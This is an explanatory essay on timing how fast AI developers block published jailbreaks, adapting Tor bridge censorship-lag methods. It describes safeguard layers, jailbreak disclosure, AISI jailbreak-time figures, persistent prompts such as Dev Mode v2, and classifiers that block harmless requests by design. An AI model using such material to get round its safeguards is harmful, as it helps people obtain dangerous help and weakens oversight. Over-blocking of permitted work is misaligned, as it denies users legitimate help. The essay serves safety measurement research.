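# Measuring how long AI companies take to block published jailbreaks, with methods from censorship research

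## What does it mean to time the blocking of a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its developer has set it up to refuse, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or working code for a cyberattack. People find new jailbreaks all the time, and many appear in research papers, code repositories or social media posts. The developer can then change something so that the published prompt no longer works. How long developers take to do this is mostly unknown.

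Researchers who study internet censorship have timed a similar kind of blocking. They tested new proxy servers every 20 minutes, starting before the release of the software that contained the servers' addresses, and recorded when China's national firewall cut the servers off. The same procedure might work on an AI model that the public can already use.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Safeguards are everything that stops a deployed model from giving help it is meant to refuse. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests by itself. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only this layer, because the company ran them on the model without the product's other protections. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier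 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classifiers are separate models, placed around the main model, that read prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tried known jailbreak techniques against the model and its filters together, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. Studies that attacked only the bare model may therefore have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

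Classifiers also block harmless requests, sometimes by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers stop many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anyone testing a jailbreak from outside the company would have to tell which model had replied.

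The last layer is action against accounts. A company can review past conversations for signs of misuse and then restrict or ban the customer. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. So two people can send the same prompt at the same time and get different results, and a tester whose account is banned will see every jailbreak fail at once, even though the company hasn't fixed any of them.

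### Filters, proxies and bridges

In censorship research, a national filter is the system a state uses to stop people inside its borders from reaching certain websites. The best known is China's, which is called the Great Firewall. A circumvention proxy is a server that lets people reach those websites anyway. The user connects to the proxy and the proxy fetches the forbidden page, so the filter detects only a connection to an ordinary-looking address. Once the censor learns that address, it can block it too.

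Tor is an anonymity network that many people also use to get around censorship. It passes each connection through several servers to hide who is talking to whom. The addresses of its ordinary servers are public, which makes them easy to block, so Tor also has unlisted entry points called bridges. A user normally has to ask for bridge addresses and receives only a few at a time. A default bridge is an exception because its address is included in Tor Browser, the network's own web browser, and anyone can read it in the source code.

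A censor could block every default bridge on the day its address appeared, but most did not try. Fifield and Tsai (2016), in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, knew of only one state censor, China's, that made some effort to block default bridges, and even that one took days or weeks. Default bridges are a useful model for published jailbreaks because in both cases the information the defender needs is public, so the delay reflects how closely the defender watches, how it decides and how fast it can act. The comparison is imperfect because a censor blocks a bridge by adding an address to a list, while an AI company has to change a system that also handles millions of harmless requests.

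### Lag, and where to start counting

Lag is the time from publication to suppression:

lag = date of suppression − date of publication

If suppression comes first, the lag is negative. The subtraction is easy enough. The trouble is that neither date is obvious.

Fifield and Tsai point out that a new bridge becomes public in stages. Someone proposes it in a public bug tracker, a developer adds it to the source code, testers receive a trial version, and finally ordinary users get the release. A defender could first have learned of the bridge at any of these publication stages. The measured delay therefore depends on which stage we count from. China's firewall blocked one group of bridges 57 days after the proposal but 36 days after the public release.

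Jailbreaks pass through similar stages, but in a less orderly way. A researcher may report a jailbreak to the company privately, then post a preprint (a paper made public before peer review), and a week later somebody puts the prompt on X, where far more people see it. Others skip the private report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that the bounty programmes for the most dangerous kinds require participants to keep their findings secret. Many people who find jailbreaks therefore publish them on X.

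Even a private report may go unread. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Timing should start with such an email if the aim is to judge how the company handles reports, but the later dates are better for judging how long the public was exposed.

An invented example shows how widely measurements of the blocking time can vary. A researcher reports a jailbreak to a company on 2 March. A preprint describing it appears on 20 March, and the prompt spreads on social media on 27 March. In daily tests, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) is about 80% through 23 March. It drops to 45% on 24 March and stays there until 6 April, when it falls to 15% and remains low.

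| Clock starts at | Lag if suppression means below 20% | Lag if suppression means below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, 2 March | 35 days | 22 days |
| Preprint, 20 March | 17 days | 4 days |
| Social media, 27 March | 10 days | −3 days |

With the stricter threshold, the three start dates give lags of 35, 17 and 10 days for the same jailbreak and company. A journalist could accurately call the company slow or quick, depending on the start date. Researchers can easily fix this half of the problem by publishing the date of every stage. The gaps between stages don't depend on when suppression came, so a reader who prefers another start date can convert the lag by adding or subtracting the gap.

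Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, the finder withholds the details until the company has had time to fix the flaw. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 works roughly this way, since researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. When publication waits for the fix, a lag counted from the preprint will be near zero or negative, however long the company took to act on the report.

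### Where to stop

The right-hand column of the table comes from the other uncertain date, the date of suppression. A bridge that China blocked went from reachable to unreachable within one 20-minute testing interval, although some blocked bridges later became reachable again at times. A jailbreak may instead become less effective gradually, as a company adjusts one layer after another. The same prompt can also fail once and then succeed, because models usually vary their answers. Researchers therefore need to write down a definition of suppression before testing starts, such that the attack success rate must fall below a fixed threshold and stay there for a stated number of tests.

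It also matters whether a company has blocked only the published wording or also its variants, meaning reworded prompts that use the same technique. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built their test attacks from public material but reworded them, because they expected companies to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation but the underlying technique to still work in a new form. They did not measure this separately. If they are right, a company can block the published wording quickly but take a very long time to block its variants.

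A real case can fit the formula badly, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government placed it under export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

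A daily test would have shown the jailbreak failing from 12 June, because the model was no longer available, and still failing on 1 July, because of the classifier. Anthropic's announcement does not give the date the company received the Amazon report or the date it finished the classifier, so an outsider cannot work out the lag, even for one of the most closely watched jailbreaks of the year.

### Two clocks that measure something else

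Existing figures on how long it takes to jailbreak a model are easy to mistake for how long companies take to block a jailbreak. The best known come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It measures the time and effort an expert attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For requests related to biological weapons, that effort rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

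In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the team's work, Davies gives the times for this comparison as about ten minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second. Davies calls the measure "pretty rough", and it does depend heavily on the subject. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The result also depends on who is attacking. In one joint project, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, which ordinary attackers cannot do.

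This measurement stops at about the point where a lag in blocking would begin. In 2026 the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify the final fix. The six hours measure how long the attack took to develop, not how long OpenAI took to block it. A jailbreak that took experts a full working day to develop might still work months after publication, while one that took ten minutes might be blocked by the next morning.

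The two measures are related in one way, since an expert needs very little time to break a model if nobody has blocked a published jailbreak that works on it. Testers needed only ten minutes for the first of Davies's two models because they used a public attack they already knew.

The second clock counts attempts. OpenAI's system card reports how often a model holds firm when an attacker has a budget of *n* tries, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is

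1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who makes 15 independent tries with a jailbreak that works 5% of the time has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. So a jailbreak can count as suppressed under a 20% threshold and still work more often than not for someone who keeps trying. The number of attempts needed measures how strong a jailbreak is at a given moment, while lag measures how long it took to become that weak. A related measure is the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools cost about $58 for the weakest of four models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest, if those two had one at all.

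### Who would use the number

For the public, the lag is the period when a dangerous technique takes no skill to find. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects this. It gives a technique the full score for "discoverability" once it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if the model is the same in both cases.

Companies would learn from these measurements whether they fix jailbreaks as quickly as they believe. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them, a description that doesn't include how long this takes. But a company that tried to block jailbreaks as fast as possible could make its product worse for everybody else. For example, the classifier Anthropic built for Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

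Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that secrecy agreements prevent policymakers and the public from seeing how quickly companies respond. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports and publish how long each model takes to fix, which could support legal deadlines. The clearinghouse would know when each private report arrived, but an outside experimenter would see only the public stages. Their times for the same jailbreak would therefore differ, and both could be correct.

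As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full proxy-style experiment on a deployed AI model. Such an experiment would test a jailbreak regularly from before its publication until it is blocked, and use controls to rule out other causes of failure.

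## How did researchers time the blocking of new proxies?

The proxy experiments grew out of a rough estimate. On 17 November 2014, Tor Browser first shipped default bridges that used a new protocol called obfs4. A Tor developer confirmed on 2 December that they were still reachable, and two comments on the Tor blog on 1 February 2015 said that China's firewall was blocking them. In *Estimating censorship lag by obfs4 blocking*, Fifield (2015) concluded from these dates that the firewall had taken between two and ten weeks to block the bridges. The estimate couldn't be narrower because nobody had tested the bridges between the December and February reports.

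To get a tighter one, somebody had to test each bridge constantly, and to start before its address became public.

### A connection attempt every 20 minutes

From December 2015, Fifield and Tsai ran a script on servers in the US, China and Iran. Every 20 minutes, the script tried to connect to each bridge on a list and recorded the time, the result and any error message. They counted each combination of internet address and port as a separate bridge, so one server could host several. A port is a number that lets a server offer several services at the same address.

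*Detecting Censor Detection* (Fifield, Tsai and Zhong, 2017) extended the tests to just over a year and added a site in Kazakhstan. Two established censorship-measurement projects, OONI and ICLab, agreed to test the same bridges from many more countries, though only once a day. The team collected about 5.9 million results. Most of the findings rest on 2.1 million results from a single network in China. The researchers had to switch between four test machines there and lost three weeks of data in August 2016.

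The researchers were lucky that Tor was adding obfs4 bridges in nearly every release during their project. Tor's developers told them about some of the bridges in advance, so they began probing those before any public mention. They began probing the others shortly after the first public mention.

For every bridge, the researchers dated four publication stages, which they called ticket filed, ticket merged, testing release and public release. A ticket is an entry in the bug tracker. Merging it adds the bridge's address to the source code, and so to the nightly builds, which are test versions compiled automatically from the latest code. Developers sometimes skipped the testing release for small fixes. The sequence usually took a few weeks. The dates let the researchers ask which stage the censor was reacting to, as well as how long the censor took to react.

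### Closing off other ways to find a bridge

China's firewall can find some proxies without reading a list of them. It looks for traffic with a recognisable pattern, then connects to the suspicious server to check what the server is running. If the firewall had found the new bridges this way, the experiment would have measured the speed of its scanning rather than its response to publication.

The obfs4 protocol prevented both steps. It makes Tor traffic look like random bytes, so at the time the traffic had no obvious pattern to recognise. Each obfs4 bridge also has its own secret, which Tor Browser users receive along with the address, and a client must prove in its first message that it knows the secret. A scanner that has only the address can't confirm that the server is a bridge, although the same kind of scan worked against the older protocols obfs2 and obfs3.

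The researchers also asked Tor's developers to keep the new bridges out of BridgeDB, the database that gives out unlisted bridges on request. That left the bug tracker, the source code and the releases as places where the censor could learn an address. Developers sometimes discussed new bridges first on private mailing lists, which Fifield and Tsai had to assume the censor hadn't infiltrated.

Nothing similar keeps a jailbreak hidden from the company that runs the model, because the company can find the prompt in its own traffic before anyone publishes it.

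### Ruling out ordinary failures

A connection can fail because the bridge has crashed, its operator has made a mistake or the network is down. The US site was the main control. If a bridge stopped answering there too, the problem was with the bridge. Because the researchers were watching the graphs, they were sometimes the first to notice that a default bridge had stopped running.

Many of the bridges also had port 22 open, which administrators use to log in to a server remotely. When the firewall blocked a bridge's port, port 22 on the same address usually kept responding. This showed that the server was still running and reachable from China, so the firewall had blocked the port rather than the whole address.

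Another control was a bridge that never appeared in any release, and the firewall never blocked it. The control is slightly imperfect, because Fifield and Tsai list the bridge as never published but also write that it appeared in BridgeDB.

The last comparison came from Orbot, the version of Tor for Android phones. Orbot shared most of its default bridges with Tor Browser but had four of its own, which used otherwise unused ports on the same machines' addresses. These four bridges were as public as Tor Browser's. The firewall left all four open for months while it blocked Tor Browser's ports on the same addresses, so it was evidently not collecting addresses from Orbot.

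### Six lags

Fifield and colleagues grouped releases that contained the same set of new bridges into batches. The table gives the dates and lags for the first six batches.

| Batch | New bridges | First public release | Blocked in China | Lag from first ticket | Lag from public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 December 2015 | 22 December 2015 | 19 days | 7 days |
| 2 | 6 | 27 January 2016 | 29 January 2016 | 13 days | 2 days |
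| 3 | 2 | 5 February 2016 | 23 February 2016 | 29 days | 18 days |
| 4 | 4 | 18 March 2016 | 29 March 2016 | 16 days | 10 days |
| 5 | 3 | 26 April 2016 | 1 June 2016 | 56 days | 35 days |
| 6 | 6 | 16 September 2016 | 22 September 2016 (three bridges) | 15 days | 6 days |

The earlier paper by Fifield and Tsai gives 11 and 36 days for the fourth and fifth batches, which matches subtracting the calendar dates. The later figures are probably lower because they count full 24-hour periods, though neither paper explains the difference. A difference of one day is unimportant here but would matter a good deal for a defender that usually reacts overnight.

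The median lag from release to blocking is 8.5 days, but the longest lag is more than 17 times the shortest. The six lags show that the censor was slow and irregular, but they are too few to predict the next one.

The 35-day lag also has two possible explanations. Tor included the three new bridges in version 5.5.5 on 26 April and in an experimental version two days later. It then released version 6.0, a major update, on 30 May, and the firewall blocked all three bridges on 1 June. The censor may have taken five weeks to block the bridges, or it may have ignored the two April versions and blocked the bridges within a day or two of 6.0's release.

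If we count from the latest release before each block instead of the first, the six lags become 4, 2, 8, 10, 1 and 1 days. Counting this way can never make a lag longer, but the difference between the two sets of numbers shows that we can learn little from a lag alone about where the time went. A defender that checks once a month and acts the next day can have the same lag as one that checks daily and takes a month to act.

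### What the timing revealed about the censor

In each of the first five batches, the censor blocked all the new bridges within the same 20-minute interval. Fifield and Tsai inferred that the censor loaded addresses into the firewall in groups rather than detecting bridges one at a time. The second batch is the best evidence for this, because its six bridges were on six different addresses. The fifth batch adds much less, since its three bridges were ports on a single server. The small number of batches barely weakens the inference, because the second batch alone is hard to explain if the firewall was finding bridges separately.

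The times of day are also suggestive. All six batch blocks came on weekdays, between about 10:00 and 17:00 in China. Fifield and colleagues took this as a sign that someone had to do part of the work by hand, while allowing that it could be a coincidence in a small sample. The weekdays alone prove little, since six random days would all be weekdays about 13% of the time. Office hours are another matter. If blocks came at random, the chance that all six would fall between 9:00 and 18:00 on a weekday would be

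(5/7 × 9/24)⁶ ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,700. So coincidence is a poor explanation, as long as the six events were independent.

Some of the blocks may have been applied automatically. Two came at 10:46 and 10:47 China time, and two others at 14:03 and 14:04, on different days months apart. Such close times are more typical of a scheduled job than of a person. Fifield and Tsai had suggested that someone finds the bridges after an unpredictable delay, and a regular automatic update then blocks them. The second paper's closer timings fit this explanation well.

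In the first six batches, the firewall never blocked a new bridge before a public release, and Fifield and Tsai concluded that the censor probably learned of bridges only from releases. This pattern is not strong evidence on its own, because the addresses had been in the source code for only about 4 to 19 days when each release came out. A censor that read the code and needed a few weeks to act would also have blocked most bridges after release.

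Better evidence came from two bridges that escaped blocking in September 2016. One of them, GreenBelt, was offline from 17 to 24 September because of a configuration error, and the firewall blocked three other bridges from its batch on 22 September. When GreenBelt came back, it was reachable from China, and the firewall didn't block its new port until 20 October. A censor copying addresses from the configuration file would have blocked it whether or not it was running. Fifield and colleagues therefore proposed that the censor was running the browser and noting which addresses it connected to, which would miss a bridge that was offline.

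A second bridge, Azadi, also escaped blocking, even though it was working normally. The researchers suggest that Tor Browser by then contained a large number of bridges and the censor didn't watch the program long enough to see it try them all. That is plausible, but the censor could have missed GreenBelt for the same reason, so being offline is no longer needed to explain its escape. Someone might instead have copied the list and checked that each server was alive before blocking it, but this would explain only GreenBelt's escape. The best single explanation of both escapes is still that the censor ran the browser, though the evidence comes from only one batch.

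### October 2016

Eight new bridges were due to appear in a public release on 15 November 2016, but the firewall blocked six of them on 19 and 20 October, a lag of about −27 days from the release. For the first time, the censor must have been using a stage before the public release to find bridges.

Over the following weeks, the firewall also went from blocking single ports to blocking the bridges' whole addresses. By the end of December, none of the bridges was reachable from the main Chinese site on any port. The researchers lost several of their controls as a result. Port 22 on one server became unreachable ten months after the firewall had blocked that server's only bridge. Orbot's four bridges, which the censor had never seemed to notice, were blocked along with the addresses they shared.

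Blocking whole addresses made some lags negative. The researchers had reserved further ports on the same servers for the release of 13 December. The firewall blocked two of these on 19 October, 42 days before the developers filed the ticket that proposed them, which gives a lag of −55 days from public release. This happened because the censor had blocked the addresses the ports were on, not because anyone in China had learned of the ports early. Similarly, a jailbreak might fail on the day it is published because the company had already blocked a related technique.

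The researchers could measure the new method's speed only on bridges with fresh addresses, so they ran a small experiment with the two that existed, nicknamed Lisbeth and NX01. Both addresses were added to the source code on 27 September, but NX01's line was commented out, so that the program would ignore it, and marked as not yet in use. The firewall blocked Lisbeth on 19 October but did not block NX01. The developers activated NX01's line on 2 December, and the firewall blocked NX01 two days later, nine days before the release.

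Fifield and colleagues inferred that a program was now reading the bridge file, because they thought a person would have seen both addresses and blocked both. That's possible, but a person might have read the comment and decided that an unused bridge could wait. A censor that still ran the browser, but had switched from public releases to nightly builds, would also have found Lisbeth and missed NX01. The pair shows that the censor reacted to active entries in the code before release, but one pair isn't enough to show how.

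The date of the change is better established. Azadi's overlooked port stayed in the bridge file until 6 October, when the developers replaced it with another port on the same server. On 20 October, the firewall blocked the new port, which had no users yet, while the old one was still open and in use. A censor working from the file before 6 October would have caught the old port. The censor therefore began working from the file between 6 October and the first blocks on 19 October, so part of Lisbeth's 22-day wait in the source code may have passed before anyone in China was looking there. NX01's two-day delay is probably a fairer measure of the new method, but it is a single observation.

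### How long does a censor take to notice a pattern?

Fifield and Tsai suggested that if a censor blocks new bridges after *n* days, circumventors could introduce new ones every *n* − 1 days. They then asked how long the censor would take to catch on, and called this time the meta-delay. Unlike the lag, which measures the censor's reaction to one proxy, the meta-delay measures its reaction to the practice of regularly replacing proxies. For jailbreaks, the nearest counterpart would be the time a company takes to start blocking a technique together with its variants, instead of blocking each published wording separately.

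The 2017 study came close to measuring a meta-delay. Starting with the release of 16 September 2016, the researchers moved several bridges to a new port with each batch. After the first move, most of the new ports gave users a few more days. The second ended with the censor blocking whole addresses, about 33 days after the first set of rotated ports came out. The meta-delay might therefore be about a month, or nearly nine months if counted from January, when developers began reusing old addresses with new ports.

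Neither figure is reliable, because the port rotation may not have caused the change. The firewall blocked the whole address of one server that had only ever run a single bridge port, so a rule like "block the address after several ports" can't explain that block. Fifield and Tsai had also published their observations on per-port blocking months earlier, together with the idea of changing ports on a schedule, and the censor could have read about both.

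Other evidence suggests that the firewall was changing its methods more generally. Dunna, O'Brien and Gill (2018), in *Analyzing China's Blocking of Unpublished Tor Bridges*, found that it blocked the whole addresses of bridges that had nothing to do with the port rotation, whereas studies from 2012 and 2015 had found that it blocked individual ports. To measure a meta-delay properly, the researchers would have needed some servers that rotated ports and some that did not, with the censor free to treat them differently.

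VPN Gate, an older network of volunteer-run proxies, gives clearer examples. Its developers launched it in March 2013 with a public list of servers. According to Fifield and colleagues' summary of the developers' account, China's firewall blocked the central directory server after three days, and a day later began to collect and block the listed proxies automatically. The developers identified the machine that was copying their list and blocked it. Within about a day, the censor started copying the list from several other places, including foreign cloud services.

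Next, the developers mixed the addresses of unrelated servers into the list, and the firewall blocked those too. The censor then stopped blocking VPN Gate for about four days, and when it resumed, it was checking that each address belonged to a proxy. It made this change about six days after the developers began adding unrelated addresses. In both cases the developers knew when they had changed tactics and saw a response specific enough to leave little doubt about its cause.

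### What a connection test misses

The script checked only whether a server would accept a connection. It therefore missed the blocking in Kazakhstan, where the firewall let connections open and then dropped the traffic. Every bridge accepted connections at every test there, but users had reported that connections stalled shortly after they began. For about seven weeks, the researchers also tried every hour to start Tor completely. Tor displays its start-up progress as a percentage, which reached 100% through some bridges but always stopped at 10% or 25% through others.

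Further tests in Kazakhstan showed that the firewall began blocking several more bridges around 26 January 2017, 43 or 71 days after public release, depending on the release. Without the fuller test, the researchers would have missed these lags. The result also weakens the finding from Iran, where every working bridge accepted connections but the researchers never ran the fuller test. A careless tester could make the same mistake with an AI model that answers a jailbreak at length but leaves out the dangerous part.

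Blocking in China was also less steady than the table suggests. Some blocked bridges became reachable again for part of each day, in a cycle of roughly 24 hours. One accepted 47% of connection attempts in spring 2016. Different bridges showed the pattern at the two Chinese sites, so it may have depended partly on the route through the network. In an earlier experiment, described in the Tor Project's *Learning more about the GFW's active probing system*, blocked bridges opened briefly about every 25 hours. One guess was that filtering equipment lets everything through while it updates its rules, but nobody confirmed it.

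At times the blocking seemed to fail altogether. On 27 March 2016, all the blocked bridges were reachable for about eight hours, and the press reported that Google, which China normally blocks, was available for part of that time. A tester who checked only that afternoon would have concluded that China had stopped blocking Tor. After the change in October, blocks on whole addresses also came and went for weeks, while blocks on individual ports stayed in place. Fifield and colleagues suspected that the firewall used two separate blocking mechanisms and that one of them was failing.

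Connections can also appear to succeed when they shouldn't. One bridge on the list had closed permanently in May 2016, which made it an accidental control. Months later, OONI's testers in four countries, including Bulgaria and Thailand, still recorded successful connections to it. In Bulgaria, some connections completed in about a millisecond while others took half a second, which suggests that something close to the tester was answering instead of the bridge.

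The most direct challenge to the probe results came from Tor's own estimates of how many people in each country connect to each bridge per day. For one old bridge, the estimates matched the probe results well. They even suggested that China had blocked the server's whole address as early as July 2016, before the researchers began testing its new ports and well before the general change in October. For another bridge, nicknamed MaBishomarim, the two sources conflicted. The Chinese probe site had been unable to reach it since November 2016, but Tor's estimates showed a large burst of users from China in the middle of that month.

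The researchers guessed that the firewall had different rules in different regions, so the bridge was blocked where they were testing and open somewhere else. If so, their precise blocking times describe one network in China and not necessarily the whole country. For most of the experiment, the blocking times at the two Chinese sites matched, which is reassuring, but two sites are very few for a country of that size.

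### Why weeks, when other blocking took minutes?

The lags look odd beside other measurements of Chinese censorship. For *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), Zhu, Phipps and colleagues repeatedly checked posts on Weibo, then China's largest microblogging site, to see when they disappeared. Nearly 30% of deletions came between 5 and 30 minutes after posting, and nearly 90% came within 24 hours. A few posts lasted weeks or months before censors deleted them. The percentages cover only deleted posts, so they don't measure how many objectionable posts were never deleted.

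The comparison isn't quite fair, because Weibo could search every post on its own service, while the firewall's operators had to find an address in someone else's software. But VPN Gate's addresses were also in someone else's list, and the firewall was blocking those automatically within days.

In a 2018 study, Dunna and colleagues set up two ordinary Tor servers, whose addresses appear in the network's public directory. They configured the servers to refuse Tor connections from China, so that the firewall could identify them only from the directory. A machine in Shanghai tested the servers every five seconds. On average, the firewall blocked them 10 minutes after their addresses appeared in the directory.

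The average is rough because it comes from only two servers, but the gap between 10 minutes and 35 days is too large for that to matter much. Both kinds of address were public. The directory is a standard list that a program can download and read, and blocking it cuts off ordinary access to Tor. Default bridges were listed in the configuration file of one browser, and until October 2016 the censor apparently had no program checking that file. The censor seems to have been slow only where it still needed a person to look for new addresses.

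The measurements can't show why the censor didn't automate its processing of the bridge file earlier. Fifield and Tsai suggested that it may have been negligent, thought Tor too unimportant to bother with, or trusted traffic recognition more. Similarly, if an AI company were slow to block a jailbreak, the delay wouldn't reveal whether the company couldn't block it, hadn't noticed it or had judged that it did little harm.

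### What has changed since 2017

Nobody appears to have repeated the release-by-release timing of default bridges since. By 2018 there may have been little left to measure in China, where Dunna and colleagues could connect to obfs4 bridges they ran privately but not to any of the public ones. The Tor Project keeps a dated log of unusual events on its network, including an internet shutdown in Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Such a log helps to date a disruption, but measuring a lag also requires the date on which the censor could first have known about the proxy.

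Blocks have also become less permanent, so a researcher who recorded only a proxy's first failure would miss any later unblocking. Dunna and colleagues found that the firewall kept a server blocked for 12 hours, then scanned it again and unblocked it if it was no longer running Tor. Each new attempt to connect restarted the 12 hours. After a later round of tests, cohosh noted in *Reachability tests for new obfs4 bridges* that at least two bridges had become reachable from China again. Another contributor to the discussion mentioned a report of a different kind of proxy becoming reachable again after as little as three days.

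A larger problem for the original design is that China's firewall can now detect traffic that looks completely random, as *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes. Because obfs4 avoided recognition by looking random, a researcher could no longer be confident that the censor could find a bridge only through its publication. The firewall applies this detection only to certain address ranges, such as those of popular data centres, and even there it blocks with a probability of 26%.

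When the detection triggers, the firewall cuts the user off from that port on the server for 120 or 180 seconds. A script that tests every 20 minutes could easily miss such a short block. The original script would probably never have triggered one, because it opened connections without sending any encrypted data. Repeating the experiment today would require sending realistic traffic many times and measuring how often it is blocked, which is also closer to what a jailbreak test requires.

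Snowflake, a system run by the Tor Project, turns volunteers' browsers into short-lived proxies. According to a measurement cited in *The Game Has Changed* (Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper, 2026), about half of these proxies leave the network every 24 hours. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) tests how this turnover affects a censor's blocklist. The researchers froze a list of all the proxies seen up to a given day and measured what share of the proxies active on later days it still covered. They concluded that a censor has to keep looking for new Snowflake proxies.

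*CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) builds proxies from small cloud programs that run for at most 15 minutes at a time and then restart under new addresses. Even if a censor blocked one of these proxies after 10 minutes, as in 2018, the proxy would soon change its address anyway. It would make more sense to measure what share of proxies is blocked at a given moment, or how long a user has to wait for one that works, than to measure the time until a proxy is blocked. Fares and colleagues use both of these measures in their simulations.

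Many users in China have moved to other tools in the meantime. In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get around the firewall. About 55% used "airports", commercial proxy services that sell cheap monthly subscriptions. The researchers recruited through circumvention forums, so the sample probably leans towards technically skilled users. Even so, a new study of default bridges would cover only a small part of what people now use. Airports distribute their servers through private subscription links, so there is no public release date from which to measure the time to blocking.

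Outsiders can also observe less of China's blocking than before. In July 2023, China began to block OONI, one of the two platforms that had extended the bridge tests beyond the team's own machines, and the number of measurements from the country fell sharply.

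## How long have published jailbreaks kept working?

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord, and found that one effective prompt had been online for over 240 days. That is nearly seven times the longest lag between a bridge's public release and its blocking in China, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 240 days are time spent online rather than time until blocking.

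### Time online and time working

Shen and colleagues knew when the prompt first appeared and that it worked when they tested it, but they had no regular tests from the months in between. The developer could have blocked it in the second month and let it through again with a later model. Prompts also stay online until somebody deletes them, so one that stopped working within a week can remain on a forum for years, and its time online would greatly overstate how long it worked.

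The 240-day figure is evidence that at least one well-known prompt still worked about eight months after publication. It is weak evidence of how long a typical prompt works, because choosing the oldest prompt that still works leaves out those that stopped working sooner.

User votes are somewhat better evidence. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024, let users vote prompts up when they worked and down when they didn't. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) recovered 188 archived copies of the site's vote counts from 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. Users could change their votes at any time, so a falling count may mean that a prompt had stopped working, or that people had found something better. The votes also don't record which model each user tried.

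Forum collections also contain many prompts that aren't general-purpose jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues kept only about 900 of the 2,674 prompts that Shen's team had labelled as jailbreaks. Many of the others were stories written to get explicit content out of a model and couldn't be combined with a different request.

### The same attacks every two weeks

The closest thing to a bridge experiment for jailbreaks is *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which retried 12 published attacks every two weeks from 19 January to 30 August 2024. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. A separate model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each answer gave the forbidden help.

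In January 2024, OpenAI answered programs' requests for GPT-3.5 with a snapshot called 0613, for 13 June 2023. A snapshot is a model version that the provider says it keeps fixed under a dated name. On 16 February, OpenAI switched those requests to a newer snapshot, 0125, and the success rates of all but one of the attacks began to decline. Prompts written by people largely stopped working, as did most of the attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Three automated methods, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, remained fairly effective.

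The three methods that still worked all generate new prompts instead of reusing a fixed one. PAIR and TAP also rewrite a prompt in response to the model's answers, so they can adapt to an updated model. This fits what Timm and colleagues expected, that exact wordings stop working while the underlying techniques carry over.

All eleven declines came with a single switch of versions, much as China's firewall blocked bridges in batches, so the test contains one observation of how OpenAI acted, not eleven measured lags. The results don't show that the company was reacting to these particular attacks. The switch came 28 days after the first test, but that doesn't measure how long the attacks kept working after publication, because they were public before the testing began.

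The JailbreakChat archive gives an earlier date for one prompt, Dev Mode v2. It was the most popular prompt on the site on 9 June 2023, so it had been public for at least 252 days when OpenAI switched versions. GPT-4 stayed on its own June 2023 snapshot throughout the test. The prompt had become only slightly less effective on GPT-4 by 30 August 2024, at least 448 days after it became public.

Neither figure cleanly measures a lag, because Dev Mode v2 was a weak jailbreak from the start. In the main comparison by Chu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the forbidden help for 53% of questions with the prompt and 44% without any jailbreak. The rate without a jailbreak was so high because the 160 questions included requests for tailored professional advice or campaign material, which company policies restricted but the models mostly answered. Researchers who use such questions and define suppression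 as a success rate below 20% might never count a jailbreak as suppressed, even after it has stopped making any difference.

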